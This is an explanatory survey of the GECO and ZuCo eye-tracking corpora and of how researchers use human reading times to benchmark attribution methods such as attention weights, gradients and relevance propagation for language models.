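# Eye-tracking corpora as benchmarks for explanations of language models: GECO and ZuCo compared

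## What explanations of language models claim and what eye trackers record

An explanation of a language model is an account of why the model produced a given output. One common kind, called an attribution, scores each word or word-piece of the input by how much it mattered. The correct scores are unknown, so researchers have looked for something outside the model to compare attributions with, and human reading is one candidate. An eye tracker uses a camera to follow a reader's gaze across a text and records how long the eyes rest on each word. Much of the English data comes from GECO, the Ghent Eye-Tracking Corpus, in which people read a whole Agatha Christie novel, and ZuCo, the Zurich Cognitive Language Processing Corpus, in which people read single sentences.

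*Relative Importance in Sentence Processing* (Hollenstein and Beinborn, 2021) shows the eye movements of two people reading a ZuCo sentence from a film review, "The soundtrack alone is worth the price of admission". One read to the end, then jumped back to "alone". The other went back several times while reading the second half. Hollenstein and Beinborn scored every word by adding up the time each reader spent on it, dividing that by the reader's total and averaging over readers. They also scored ZuCo's sentences with BERT, a language model from Google that predicts hidden words from the words around them. They hid one token at a time and measured how sensitive BERT's score for the hidden token was to small changes in each token of the sentence.

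The same nine words now have two rows of numbers, one from the attribution and one from the eye tracker. If the rows match, the attribution may have found the words BERT relied on, and these may also be the words that took people more effort to read. But the rows could also match because the attribution resembles human reading patterns, whether or not BERT relied on those words.

### From a model's computation to a score per token

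BERT and its successors are transformers. A transformer turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, the attention mechanism computes a new vector for every position as a weighted mixture of that position's own vector and the vectors at other positions. The attention weights are the proportions of that mixture, so they are never negative and sum to one. Each layer computes several such mixtures in parallel, in units called heads.

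Last-layer attention is the simplest attribution to extract. Researchers average the final layer's attention weights over its heads and score each token by the weight its position receives. In a classifier, they usually use the attention from a special token at the start of the input, whose final vector feeds the decision. The model has already computed these weights, so the scores take almost no extra computation. By the final layer, however, the vector at the position of "soundtrack" no longer represents that word alone, because every earlier layer has mixed in information from the surrounding tokens.

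First-layer attention is the same measure applied to the model's first layer, where each vector still represents its own token, so a weight on the fourth position is a weight on the fourth token. It leaves out everything the later layers do.

In *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, Abnar and Zuidema (2020) proposed attention flow, which covers the whole stack of layers. They treat attention weights as the capacities of pipes running from each layer to the one below. Because a transformer also adds each token's vector to the output of attention, they first average the attention matrix with an identity matrix (0.5W + 0.5I). A token's score is the largest flow that can run from the output position down to that token without exceeding any pipe's capacity. A single path through pipes with capacities of 0.6 and 0.3 can carry 0.3. Their related method, attention rollout, multiplies the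 weights along each path, which gives 0.18 in this example, and adds up the results for all paths.

Abnar and Zuidema tested which version of attention best tracked a small six-layer transformer trained to predict whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They blanked out each input token in turn and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. Then they computed the rank correlation between those changes and the attention scores, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The correlation was 0.69 for first-layer attention, 0.29 for last-layer attention, and 0.70 for attention flow from the last layer. These figures come from a task in which one noun usually determines the answer. On DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, none of the attention scores had a correlation above 0.14 with input gradients.

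Gradient saliency does without the attention weights. The gradient of the output with respect to a token's input vector gives the rate at which the output changes as that vector shifts slightly in each direction. Its length is a single number per token. In Hollenstein and Beinborn's version, the score of token j when token i is hidden is

s(i, j) = ‖∂f(i) / ∂x(j)‖,

where f(i) is the model's score for the correct hidden token and x(j) is the input vector of token j. They divide the scores by the maximum and sum over all the hidden positions i.

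Bastings and Filippova (2020), in *The elephant in the interpretability room*, would call this quantity "sensitivity". They reserve "saliency" for methods that also use the token's actual vector, for instance by multiplying it by the gradient. The difference matters because an output can change sharply when a word's vector is altered, even if its present value contributed little. Gradients can also shrink towards zero once a model is confident. Integrated gradients addresses this by averaging the gradient over many steps between a blank input and the real one.

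Layer-wise relevance propagation starts with the model's output score and distributes it backwards through the network. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015) introduced it for image classifiers. Each unit divides its relevance among the units that fed it, under rules that depend on the type of layer. The simplest rule divides relevance in proportion to each input's contribution, so a unit with 6 points of relevance whose inputs contributed 2 and 1 passes back 4 and 2. The total stays equal to the output score at every layer. At the input, each element has one value, which can count for or against the prediction, as *What is relevant in a text document?* explains for text classifiers. Transformers need their own rules, and implementations differ. According to *A Close Look at Decomposition-based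 XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025), early ones applied the rules inside the attention blocks but left out the feed-forward blocks between them.

### The dispute over attention weights

Attention weights look like an explanation because they give one number per word, and a heat map of them often highlights sensible words. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, reasoned that if the weights explain predictions, they should agree with other measures of word importance, and changing them should change the prediction. They tested this mostly on BiLSTMs with a single attention layer on top. BiLSTMs are an older type of network that processes a text word by word in both directions.

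Neither expectation held consistently. The rank agreement between attention and gradients (measured by Kendall's τ, which is similar to the Spearman correlation) averaged about 0.4 on film-review sentences and about 0.1 on posts about hockey and baseball. For one hostile film review, the trained attention weights were concentrated on "waste", but Jain and Wallace found another set of weights that was concentrated on "was" and left the prediction unchanged at 0.01. When they replaced the BiLSTM with a simple network that handles each word separately, the agreement between attention and gradients rose to between 0.65 and 0.81 on the classification tasks. The low agreement therefore seems to come from mixing information from different words before attention is applied, and a transformer repeats this mixing at every layer. Jain and Wallace added that gradients are not a ground truth either.

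Within months, Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) objected in *Attention is not not Explanation* that Jain and Wallace had adjusted the weights one text at a time, detached from the network that computes them. This leaves so much freedom that finding an alternative is no surprise. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained complete rival models to match the original's predictions with different attention weights. On a large set of film reviews, one rival kept its accuracy (an F1 score of 0.905, on a scale up to 1) with very different attention. But when they fixed its weights into a simple word-by-word classifier, F1 was only 0.700, against 0.905 with the ordinary weights. Trained attention therefore carries information about which words matter. They still accepted that a rival with different attention and the same predictions is a concern for anyone seeking the one true explanation, but held that attention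 may offer one explanation among several.

Bastings and Filippova thought the debate over attention as an explanation had lost sight of its purpose. If a developer wants to know which input words mattered to a prediction, saliency methods based on gradients, propagation or deletion are designed to find them. These methods usually follow the computation from input to output, while an attention weight describes one point along the way. Convenience is a weak reason to use attention instead, since a gradient takes one line of code to compute. Bastings and Filippova also thought saliency had limits, because a score for each token cannot show how words act in combination.

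More recent studies mostly test what can be recovered from attention weights with further processing. In *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025) found that plain averages over heads poorly predicted the effect of deleting tokens for one of their models, Phi-3.5-mini. They then learned a separate coefficient for each head from 2,000 training examples, with 32 random deletions per example. The resulting weighted sum did about as well as running many deletions for every new text. *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025) describes other methods, which multiply attention weights by gradients. Some researchers still use the weights directly. *Explainable Statute Prediction via Attention-based Model and LLM Prompting* (2025) treats attention over the sentences of a court case as a partial explanation and checks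 it by removing the sentences with the highest weights.

Evidence against reading importance directly from attention weights continues to accumulate. In *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, Dangal and Shakya (2026) increased the attention weight on articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24 percent, but predictions in GPT-2 and a small Llama model did not improve. The study is small, its largest model has about three billion parameters, and it confirmed the shift in attention only over short distances. Its result is still consistent with other evidence that averaged raw attention is unsafe as an explanation unless someone has checked it on the model in question. This matters for gaze studies because several have compared last-layer attention with human eye movements.

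### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of the dispute arose because people used the word "explanation" for two different aims. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process by which the model reached its output. An explanation can have either without the other.

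Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. People using the system would make better decisions, because they could trust the answer when the highlights looked sensible. But every highlight would misrepresent what the model did. Jacovi and Goldberg think a plausible but unfaithful explanation could be the worst outcome in a courtroom, where a judge might mistake the highlights for the model's real reasons.

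Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judgement of an explanation's quality should play no part in testing its faithfulness, since people who already knew how the model worked would not need the explanation. They also rule out using correct answers supplied by people, because a method has to explain the model's mistakes as well as its successes. That leaves tests on the model itself, such as erasing the words an attribution ranks highest and checking whether the output changes. Bastings and Filippova point out that a sentence with words missing may change the output simply because it resembles nothing in the training data. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that any method will prove perfectly faithful, and would rather measure degrees of faithfulness for particular models, tasks and inputs.

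Sun (2026), in the Copenhagen doctoral thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, still defines plausibility and faithfulness in nearly the same way, and warns that readable, persuasive explanations may misrepresent the model. According to Sun, researchers commonly use an explanation's agreement with words that people have highlighted as a proxy for plausibility. Gaze data also come from people, so a high score against them needs further argument before it can count as evidence of faithfulness.

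### What the eyes do in reading

During reading, the eyes rest on one spot, typically for 200 to 250 milliseconds (a fixation), and then jump several letters in a few hundredths of a second (a saccade). Readers take in almost no new text during a saccade. Most saccades in English go right, but roughly one in ten goes back to earlier text (a regression). Readers also skip about a third of the words on the first pass, mainly short, frequent or predictable ones such as "the".

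Psychologists treat reading time as a sign of effort because of Marcel Just and Patricia Carpenter's 1980 assumption that the eyes stay on a word for as long as the mind is working on it. Decades of experiments support a looser version. Readers spend longer on long and rare words, and they look back when a sentence is ambiguous. The link is loose because readers preview the next word, and because difficulty with one word can lengthen the fixation on the next. A skipped word gets no fixation time on that pass, although the reader has often recognised it without looking directly at it.

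Hollenstein and Beinborn also use a word's share of the processing effort to approximate its relative importance in the sentence. This is a choice about what "importance" should mean. For example, readers may look at a rare surname for a long time even though it contributes nothing to whether a review is favourable.

### Comparing the two rows

Milliseconds and gradients have no common unit, so researchers usually compare the order in which the two methods rank the words. The Spearman correlation, ρ, does this. Take an invented sentence of five words with invented scores:

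| Word | Share of reading time | Rank | Model's score | Rank | Difference in rank, squared |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The | 0.05 | 5 | 0.1 | 5 | 0 |
| film | 0.20 | 3 | 0.9 | 2 | 1 |
| bored | 0.35 | 1 | 1.0 | 1 | 0 |
| everyone | 0.25 | 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 4 |
| tonight | 0.15 | 4 | 0.4 | 3 | 1 |

The squared differences add up to 6. For n words with no ties, ρ = 1 − 6 × (sum of squared differences) / (n(n² − 1)). Here that is 1 − 36/120 = 0.70. ρ is 1 when the two orders are identical and −1 when one is the reverse of the other. It depends only on the order of the scores, so it would stay the same if the model's score for "bored" were 50 instead of 1.0.

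A random ranking of five words has a 14 in 120 chance of reaching a ρ of 0.70 or higher, so the result for a single short sentence is weak evidence of agreement between model and reader. Hollenstein and Beinborn computed ρ for each sentence and averaged over 4,926 sentences from GECO and 924 from ZuCo. When they shuffled the model's scores, the average fell to zero.

Gaze data is practical because averaging over thousands of sentences requires human data for all of them. The usual alternative is to pay annotators to mark the words that justify an answer, which is slow and records what people say mattered after they have stopped to think about it. An eye tracker records a measurement for every word as people read, without any manual marking. Researchers hope that a corpus recorded once, for the study of reading, can be used to score any number of explanation methods.

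## GECO: readers of a whole novel

Psychologists at Ghent University and the University of Southampton built GECO for research on bilingualism. They wanted to know how people read long texts in a second language, and no existing corpus had the data to show this. The earlier Dundee corpus covers ten English and ten French speakers reading newspaper articles in their own language, and several others use short, unconnected sentences. In *Presenting GECO*, Cop, Dirix and colleagues (2016) released the eye movements of 33 people reading a detective novel. Many papers cite the article as 2017, the year it appeared in print.

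Fourteen of the readers were English monolinguals from Southampton. The other 19 were Dutch speakers from Ghent who had started learning English at age 11 on average. All were psychology students, mostly in their early twenties, who took part for course credit or money. The monolinguals read the whole book in English. The bilinguals read chapters 1 to 7 in one language and chapters 8 to 13 in the other, and about half started in Dutch. One bilingual read only the first half. Researchers who work on English text often use only the monolingual data. *Measuring the Impact of (Psycho-)Linguistic and Readability Features* (2022), for example, uses it to predict eye movements from properties of the text.

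### The book

Cop and colleagues started from novels on Project Gutenberg, a free online library, so that copyright would not stop anyone from reusing the text. They wanted a book that existed in many languages and took about four hours to read. Among the candidates, they chose the one whose word frequencies came closest to those of everyday language, for which they used a large collection of film and television subtitles. Their measure was the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If P(w) is the share of the book's words that are the word w, and Q(w) is the same share in the subtitles, then

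D(P‖Q) = Σ P(w) log(P(w) / Q(w)),

summed over all words. The result is zero when the two distributions are identical and grows as they diverge. Swapping P and Q changes the result, so Cop and colleagues averaged the two directions. Agatha Christie's *The Mysterious Affair at Styles*, from 1920, came out closest, with an average of 0.598.

The novel is easy to read. It scores 81.3 on the Flesch Reading Ease scale, which runs from 0 to 100 and gives higher scores to text with shorter words and sentences. Its score on another formula, SMOG, corresponds to 7.4 years of schooling. The English text has 54,364 words, 5,012 of them distinct, and the Dutch translation has 59,716 words. English sentences average 10.6 words but range from 1 to 69. The shortest ones are of little use to a benchmark that ranks the words within each sentence, because ρ can only be 1 or −1 for a two-word sentence.

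### Four sessions in front of a camera

The novel appeared on screen in paragraphs, with at most 145 words at a time. *Eye Movement Patterns in Natural Reading* (Cop, Drieghe and Duyck, 2015), an earlier article on the same recordings, gives a maximum of ten lines. The lines were triple-spaced and set in a fixed-width font. Readers pressed a button to move on and could not return to an earlier screen. A regression in GECO can therefore reach back several sentences, but only within the current screen.

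An EyeLink 1000 eye tracker measured the position of each reader's right eye 1,000 times a second. The Ghent readers used a tower-mounted version with a chinrest, and the Southampton readers used a desktop version. Before reading, each person looked at nine points in known positions to calibrate the software that converts images of the eye into positions on the screen. The experimenters repeated this calibration every ten minutes. They also ran a short check, called a drift correction, each time a new screen appeared, and recalibrated if the error exceeded half a degree of visual angle.

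Half a degree covered one and a half letters in this set-up, so an error within the limit could still shift a fixation from the last letter of "the" to the space after it, or onto the first letter of the next word. Such errors should partly cancel out over a whole novel, but they add noise to the data for any single short word.

Each reader came for four sessions of an hour and a half. After every chapter, they answered multiple-choice questions about the story, with more questions for longer chapters. The monolinguals got 78 percent right on average. The questions encouraged readers to pay attention but gave them nothing to search for in the text, so the gaze data come from people following the story.

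### Reading times and skipped words

For their statistics, Cop and colleagues dropped all fixations shorter than 100 milliseconds, which they considered unlikely to reflect language processing. They then removed reading times more than 2.5 standard deviations from a reader's own mean in that language. They also excluded skipped words from the averages. The table gives the results for five standard measures, which differ in how many fixations they include.

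| Measure | Monolinguals, English (ms) | Bilinguals, Dutch (ms) | Bilinguals, English (ms) | Reliability, monolinguals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First fixation on a word | 214 | 209 | 222 | .649 |
| Only fixation, for words fixated once | 215 | 210 | 224 | .701 |
| Gaze duration (all fixations before the eyes leave the word) | 232 | 226 | 250 | .883 |
| Total reading time (all fixations, including later returns) | 264 | 256 | 296 | .907 |
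| Go-past time (includes rereading before moving on) | 298 | 286 | 332 | .765 |

For monolinguals, the average total reading time is only 50 milliseconds longer than the average first fixation, which suggests that most words were fixated only once. A minority took far longer, with total reading times reaching 1,060 milliseconds even after outliers were removed (the standard deviation is 127 milliseconds). None of the measures was normally distributed, even after a log transformation. A rank correlation such as ρ is not much affected by such extreme values.

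The monolinguals skipped 38 percent of words on the first pass, and the bilinguals skipped 34 percent in Dutch and 31 percent in English. Individual rates varied a good deal, with one monolingual skipping 22 percent of words and another 52 percent. The averages exclude skipped words, so 264 milliseconds is the average time people spent on a word when they looked at it. A benchmark needs a number for every word, including those that many readers never fixated, so its figures will not match those in the table.

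The downloadable files still contain the fixations under 100 milliseconds, so two research groups can compute different reading times from the same recordings. In *Eye-Tracking-while-Reading*, a survey of reading corpora, Jakobi, Reich and colleagues (2026) warn that whether the minimum fixation length is set at 50 or 150 milliseconds affects every word-level measure computed afterwards. They want researchers to publish these settings with the data, and they maintain pymovements, a software package that can apply the same processing to many corpora.

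### How far the readers agree

If reading times depended mostly on the habits and lapses of individuals, an average over 14 people would be a poor standard for anything. Cop and colleagues checked this with split-half reliability. The method divides the readers into two groups, averages each word's reading time within each group, and correlates the two sets of averages across all the words. This gives the reliability of an average over half of the readers. The Spearman–Brown formula converts it into an estimate for the full group:

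R = 2r / (1 + r),

where r is the correlation between the halves. The monolinguals' value of .907 for total reading time corresponds to a correlation of about .83 between two groups of seven. For first fixations, the value of .649 corresponds to only .48.

Total reading time is probably more reliable than first fixation duration because it varies more from word to word. A long or rare word draws extra fixations and later returns from most people, while the first fixation on almost any word lasts about a fifth of a second. This makes total reading time and gaze duration better benchmark measures than first fixation duration. Noise also limits the score that an attribution could reach. Under the usual assumptions about random error, the correlation between a noisy measure and anything else cannot exceed the square root of the measure's reliability, which is .95 for total reading time and .81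 for first fixations. Disagreement among the readers would therefore explain little of a weak correlation between an attribution and total reading time across the book.

The same formula, run backwards, estimates how well two single readers would agree. For total reading time the estimate is about .41, though gaps from skipped words make it imprecise. One person's record of one sentence is therefore a much weaker standard than GECO's stable average across readers.

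The .907 is less reassuring than it looks because it leaves out skipped words, which a benchmark has to include, and covers the whole book at once, with all its contrasts between short common words and long rare ones. Hollenstein and Beinborn computed their correlations one sentence at a time. A ten-word sentence has fewer of these contrasts, so the readers' averages may well agree less on the ranking of the words. *Presenting GECO* has no reliability figure for single sentences.

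### Fourteen students and one author

Fourteen readers is a normal number for this kind of corpus. According to *The Copenhagen Corpus of Eye Tracking Recordings from Natural Reading* (2022), most comparable English corpora have between 10 and 20 people reading the same text. The Provo corpus has eye movements from 84 people, but its 55 short passages total only 2,689 words, a twentieth of GECO's English text. Jakobi and colleagues count more than a thousand readers in MECO, a newer set of recordings made in many countries, but those readers are spread over many languages.

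More readers of the same kind would add little to the reliability of GECO's averages. By the Spearman–Brown formula, doubling the monolingual group to 28 would raise the reliability of total reading time from .907 to about .95. The greater limitation is that these readers were psychology students at one English university, and their high agreement doesn't show how older people or weak readers would divide their time over the same sentences. The bilinguals' results give some idea of how much the reader matters. In a set of 210 closely matched Dutch and English sentences, Cop, Drieghe and Duyck found that the bilinguals took 17 percent longer per sentence in English than in Dutch and made 13 percent more fixations. The slowdown was larger in longer sentences, and word frequency mattered more in the second language, so the ranking of words by reading time could also change.

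The choice of a single novel limits the text in a similar way. In *GECO-CN*, a Chinese–English successor to the corpus, Sui, Dirix and colleagues (2022) caution that results from a murder mystery may not carry over to other fiction, let alone to non-fiction. They cite an earlier review in which people read fiction at 260 words a minute and non-fiction at 238. Christie's vocabulary is close to that of everyday English, but all 54,364 words share one author's style and subject, so they are a narrower sample of English than the same number of words from many authors would be. The book's free availability may also be a drawback now, because the collections of public-domain books used to train language models may include it.

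### Different counts of the same text

Studies report different sizes for GECO. *Presenting GECO* gives 5,031 English sentences in its text and 5,300 in a table. Sui and colleagues count 5,242 sentences and 56,841 words in the English version, and explain that the original word count omits some names and numbers that are in the released data. *Entity Recognition at First Sight* (2019), which used gaze to help a program find names in text, has 5,424 sentences and 68,606 tokens. Its token count is probably larger because it treats punctuation marks as separate tokens. Hollenstein and Beinborn's benchmark uses 4,926 sentences.

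These differences arise when researchers fit the recordings to the units their software requires. The files also contain mistakes, such as strings like "it...the" stored as a single word. *Classifying Referential and Non-referential It Using Gaze* (2020), a study of the word "it", found 1,052 usable instances in the novel and had to discard others because of this problem. Each such string has one reading time, but a language model splits it into several tokens. Researchers have to decide whether to repair these cases, drop them or drop the whole sentence. The effect on an average over thousands of sentences is probably small, but two published correlations "on GECO" need not come from the same text.

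### Chinese readers and a machine translation

GECO-CN is one of two later corpora that use the same novel. Sui and colleagues recorded 30 native Chinese speakers studying in Belgium as they read half of the book in Chinese and half in English. In English, their total reading time averaged 374 milliseconds a word, compared with 264 for the Southampton monolinguals. In Chinese, they skipped 72 percent of words on the first pass. Sui and colleagues attribute this partly to the many one-character words in natural Chinese text and partly to the continuing story, which makes words easier to predict. Reliability for total reading time was still .84 in Chinese and .94 in English. *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal* (2026) used 895,938 observations from the Chinese half to test whether words to which a language model assigns low probability take people longer to read.

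In *GECO-MT*, Colman, Fonteyne and colleagues (2022) had 20 Dutch-speaking students alternate between the published Dutch translation and a 2019 Google Translate version. About two thirds of the machine-translated sentences contained at least one error. For example, a "good yarn about old times" became a good ball of wool. The students nonetheless scored about as well on the comprehension questions after the machine translation (82 percent) as after the human one (86 percent). The team built GECO-MT to show how translation errors affect reading. It cannot be used to test explanations of the translation system itself, because Google's service does not give access to the model's internal values. *EMTeC* (2024), a separate corpus of people reading machine-generated text, does include such values, linking each word to the attention scores and hidden states of the model that generated it.

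## ZuCo: readers of single sentences, with and without a task

GECO's readers were following the story of a novel, but many language models perform a narrower task, such as deciding whether a film review is favourable. If an attribution for such a model differs from the gaze of GECO's readers, the reason may be that the readers were not judging anything. ZuCo has less text than GECO, but its sentences come with labels on which researchers can train such a model, and for some of these sentences the readers had the same task as the model.

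Researchers at ETH Zurich and the University of Zurich built the corpus for machine learning. As Hollenstein, Rotsztejn and colleagues (2018) explain in *ZuCo, a simultaneous EEG and eye-tracking resource for natural sentence reading*, software for tasks like sentiment analysis learns from thousands of sentences that people have labelled by hand. The researchers hoped that recordings of eye movements and brain activity could replace some of this labelling. They therefore chose to record more sentences rather than more readers, and advised anyone who uses the data to form a hypothesis about human reading to test it on more people.

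The 12 readers were native English speakers aged 22 to 54, a wider age range than GECO's students. Each read 1,107 sentences (21,629 words) over two sessions of two to three hours, wearing a net of 128 electrodes that recorded the brain's electrical activity (electroencephalography, or EEG). Earlier EEG experiments usually showed words one at a time so that researchers knew which word the brain was processing, but readers then couldn't skip words or look back. In ZuCo, the eye tracker's timings link each stretch of EEG to a word, so people could read whole sentences at their own pace. The surroundings were less natural, because readers sat alone in a dark, shielded room with their chin on a rest and had to keep as still as possible.

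### The three tasks of ZuCo 1.0

For sentiment reading, Hollenstein and colleagues drew 400 sentences at random from the very positive, very negative and neutral ones in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a collection of film-review sentences with sentiment labels. They told participants to read each sentence and press a button to continue. For 47 of the sentences, participants then rated the film from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Their ratings matched the treebank's labels 80 percent of the time on average, with individual readers ranging from 54 to 91 percent.

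For natural reading, participants read 300 Wikipedia sentences about well-known people and answered occasional multiple-choice questions about the content, such as who someone's childhood hero was. They got 88 percent right. The article reports 68 questions, but every reader's score is a multiple of 1/36, so the scores were probably calculated from 36 questions.

For task-specific reading, people searched 407 similar Wikipedia sentences for a relation, meaning a particular kind of fact about a person. The nine relations included employer, education, award and political affiliation. For example, "Lincoln was the first Republican president" contains a political affiliation. Each block of sentences covered one relation and came after a definition and three practice sentences. Every sentence appeared with a yes-or-no question in the corner of the screen. Readers answered 93 percent correctly,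 though one scored 79 percent. Always pressing "yes" would have scored 82 percent, because only 72 sentences lacked the relation.

### From the screen to a record for each word

Each sentence appeared alone, always in the same position, on up to seven lines of at most 13 words. The lines were triple-spaced and the words double-spaced, which makes it easier to tell which word a reader is looking at. Readers had no earlier text to draw on and could make regressions only within the sentence. Presenting sentences this way suits comparisons with a model that also receives one sentence at a time. A GECO reader who reads "he" in chapter 9 has eight chapters of context that a model given only that sentence lacks.

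The eye tracker measured gaze position 500 times a second, half as often as in GECO. Its software detected the fixations, and Hollenstein and colleagues assigned each one to a word. They widened the area around each word until it met its neighbours, so that no fixation fell into a gap. Because a small measurement error could place a fixation between two lines, they also fitted a Gaussian mixture model for each sentence. This model describes the heights of the gaze points as a set of bell curves, one per line of text, and they assigned each point to the best-fitting line. They excluded points far from the text and left fixations shorter than 100 milliseconds out of the reading times.

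For each reader and word, the files contain the same five reading times as GECO, from first fixation to go-past time, along with number of fixations, pupil size and the matching EEG measurements. The raw recordings are also available, so researchers can set other thresholds.

The article's total of 154,173 fixations includes only those from the first pass through the text, which the team used to check the EEG data. The total including regressions is higher. The table breaks down the 154,173 fixations by task, and its last two rows are calculated from the article's totals and averages.

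| | Sentiment reading | Natural reading | Task-specific reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences | 400 | 300 | 407 |
| Words | 7,079 | 6,386 | 8,164 |
| Average words per sentence | 17.7 | 21.3 | 20.1 |
| Average seconds per sentence | 5.5 | 7.2 | 4.2 |
| First-pass fixations, all readers | 56,743 | 48,723 | 48,707 |
| Seconds per word | 0.31 | 0.34 | 0.21 |
| First-pass fixations per word and reader | 0.67 | 0.64 | 0.50 |

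All 12 readers spent less time per sentence when searching for a relation than when reading similar sentences naturally. The drop varied widely. One reader went from 8.4 seconds to 2.5, and another only from 6.4 to 5.6.

### Is sentiment reading a task?

Hollenstein and colleagues count sentiment reading as normal reading, their term for natural reading. Yet their overview of the experiment describes the task as reading the sentences and rating the films, which seems to mean that people rated every one. Later researchers have classified the task in different ways. *Decoding EEG Brain Activity for Multi-Modal Natural Language Processing* includes it among the normal reading tasks, and *Reverse-Engineering the Reader* (2024) pools its data with the Wikipedia comprehension data. *Exploring the relationship between features calculated from contextual embeddings and EEG* uses only the Wikipedia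 comprehension task, as the closest to natural reading. *RAG-based EEG-to-Text Translation Using Deep Learning and LLMs* (2026) describes sentiment reading as a separate task in which people evaluate each sentence after reading it, but merges its data with the natural reading data. Several studies that compare gaze with explanations treat sentiment reading as task-specific, like the search for relations.

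The corpus authors have the better case. Readers were not told to look for sentiment, and 88 percent of the sentences had no rating question. In the table, their pace and number of first-pass fixations are close to those for natural reading and far from those for task-specific reading. But the rating question was always the same, so readers could anticipate it, unlike a question about a childhood hero. Some may have judged every film in case the question came up. The pace comparison also uses different texts, and similar speeds do not prove that people looked at the same words.

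When a study reports that a sentiment classifier's attributions match "task-specific" gaze, that gaze mostly reflects ordinary reading of film reviews, perhaps with some attention to the reviewer's verdict. A weak match would not show that the model judges sentiment differently from people, because the readers hardly had to judge it.

### ZuCo 2.0 and the sentences with two readings

ZuCo 1.0 makes it hard to compare natural with task-specific reading because everyone read naturally in the first session and searched for relations in the second, on another day. Electrode positions and people's eye movements vary from day to day, so a difference between the tasks could be due to the change of day. Hollenstein, Troendle and colleagues gave this as a main reason for recording a second corpus in *ZuCo 2.0* (2019, though most papers cite it as 2020).

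ZuCo 2.0 recorded 19 new readers and kept 18, because there were problems calibrating the eye tracker for one. In a single session, each read 739 sentences from Wikipedia and no film reviews. They read 349 of the sentences naturally and 390 while looking for one of seven relations. The tasks alternated in 14 blocks of about 50 sentences, with a short break and some practice sentences between blocks. 100 of the natural and 85 of the task-specific sentences also appear in ZuCo 1.0, so up to 30 people have read them.

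Task-specific reading was again faster, but by less. Readers averaged 0.30 seconds per word in natural reading and 0.23 in task-specific reading, a drop of about a quarter, compared with more than a third in ZuCo 1.0. Some of the larger drop in ZuCo 1.0 may therefore have come from its separate sessions, although the readers also differed. Three of the 18 readers spent more time per word in task-specific reading. One of them labelled only 57 percent of the sentences correctly, when answering "yes" every time would have scored 83 percent, so giving readers a task does not guarantee that they all carry it out.

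People searching for an answer often stopped reading as soon as they found it. Hollenstein and colleagues show two sentences about company founders in which fixations continue to the end during natural reading but stop after the decisive words during the search. A word near the end can therefore have a reading time of zero because the reader never reached it. A model processes the whole sentence, so its attribution can still give that word a high score.

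Most of the sentences in the two tasks differ, which makes it hard to separate the effect of the task from that of the text. If people spend a long time on "Republican" when looking for a political affiliation, this may be because the word answers the question or because it has ten letters. ZuCo 1.0 therefore includes 48 sentences in both tasks, and ZuCo 2.0 includes 63. The length, frequency and position of each word in these sentences are the same in both readings.

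These sentences can be used to test explanations of a model that has learned to detect a relation such as political affiliation. The test compares the model's attributions with the gaze of people who searched the sentences for that relation and of people who read them naturally. If the attributions correlate equally well with both, the match probably reflects something common to all reading, such as more time spent on long, rare words. A closer match with the searchers would suggest that the attributions share something with the way people look for that relation.

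The test has limited statistical power. For a 20-word sentence and a random ranking, the Spearman correlation ρ has a standard deviation of 1/√(20 − 1), or about 0.23. The mean over 63 such sentences has a standard deviation of about 0.03. A difference of 0.15 between the two kinds of reading would be detectable, but one of 0.03 could easily be due to chance.

People may also read a sentence faster the second time, even if the task hasn't changed. *Déjà Vu?* (2025) tested whether a classifier could tell a first reading of a text from a second. Using reading speed alone, the classifier scored about 65 out of 100 from one reading and about 88 when it could compare both. In ZuCo 1.0, people always read the 48 sentences naturally before searching them, and in ZuCo 2.0 the order was the same for all readers, so averaging over readers doesn't remove this effect.

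### Detecting the task from the eyes

If the task changes how people read, a classifier should be able to identify the task from the recordings. In *Reading Task Classification Using EEG and Eye-Tracking Data*, Hollenstein, Tröndle and colleagues (2021) gave a linear classifier nine numbers for each sentence a person read, including the share of words without a fixation, the number of fixations per word and the average saccade size. Trained and tested on sentences read by the same person, the classifier had a median accuracy of 82 percent for ZuCo 1.0 and 70 percent for ZuCo 2.0.

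The higher figure is a reason for caution about ZuCo 1.0, because much of the apparent effect of the task could be an effect of the recording day. The team had recorded half of the sentiment sentences in each of the two sessions. They tested whether the classifier could tell the sessions apart from those sentences alone, where the task never changed. Its accuracy from eye movements was only 5 to 10 percentage points lower than with equal numbers of natural and task-specific sentences. With EEG, the classifier needed only the first tenth of a sentence's fixations to exceed 99 percent accuracy for most readers of ZuCo 1.0.

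ZuCo 2.0 gives better evidence because readers did both tasks in the same session. Using eye movements, the classifier identified which of the 14 blocks a sentence came from only slightly better than chance. It often mistook a block for another with the same task, as expected if people change how they read with each instruction. The classifier separated the two kinds of reading more accurately for people who spent less time on each sentence during the search (ρ = −0.75).

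A practical system would have to work on people it had never seen. For this purpose, Hollenstein, Tröndle and colleagues (2023), in *The ZuCo benchmark on cross-subject reading task classification*, released a public test. Developers train on 16 of the ZuCo 2.0 readers and submit predictions for ten new ones, whose labels stay hidden. The new readers followed the same procedure, but their sentences are shuffled in the released data, so that a system can't simply recognise the blocks. The team published these starting results:

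| Input to the classifier | Accuracy on new readers |
|---|---|
| Random guess | 0.50 |
| Readability of the sentence | 0.53 |
| Words of the sentence, encoded by BERT | 0.65 |
| Eye movements | 0.69 |
| Eye movements and average EEG power | 0.68 |
| EEG from separate electrodes | 0.55 |
| The same EEG, compressed | 0.58 |

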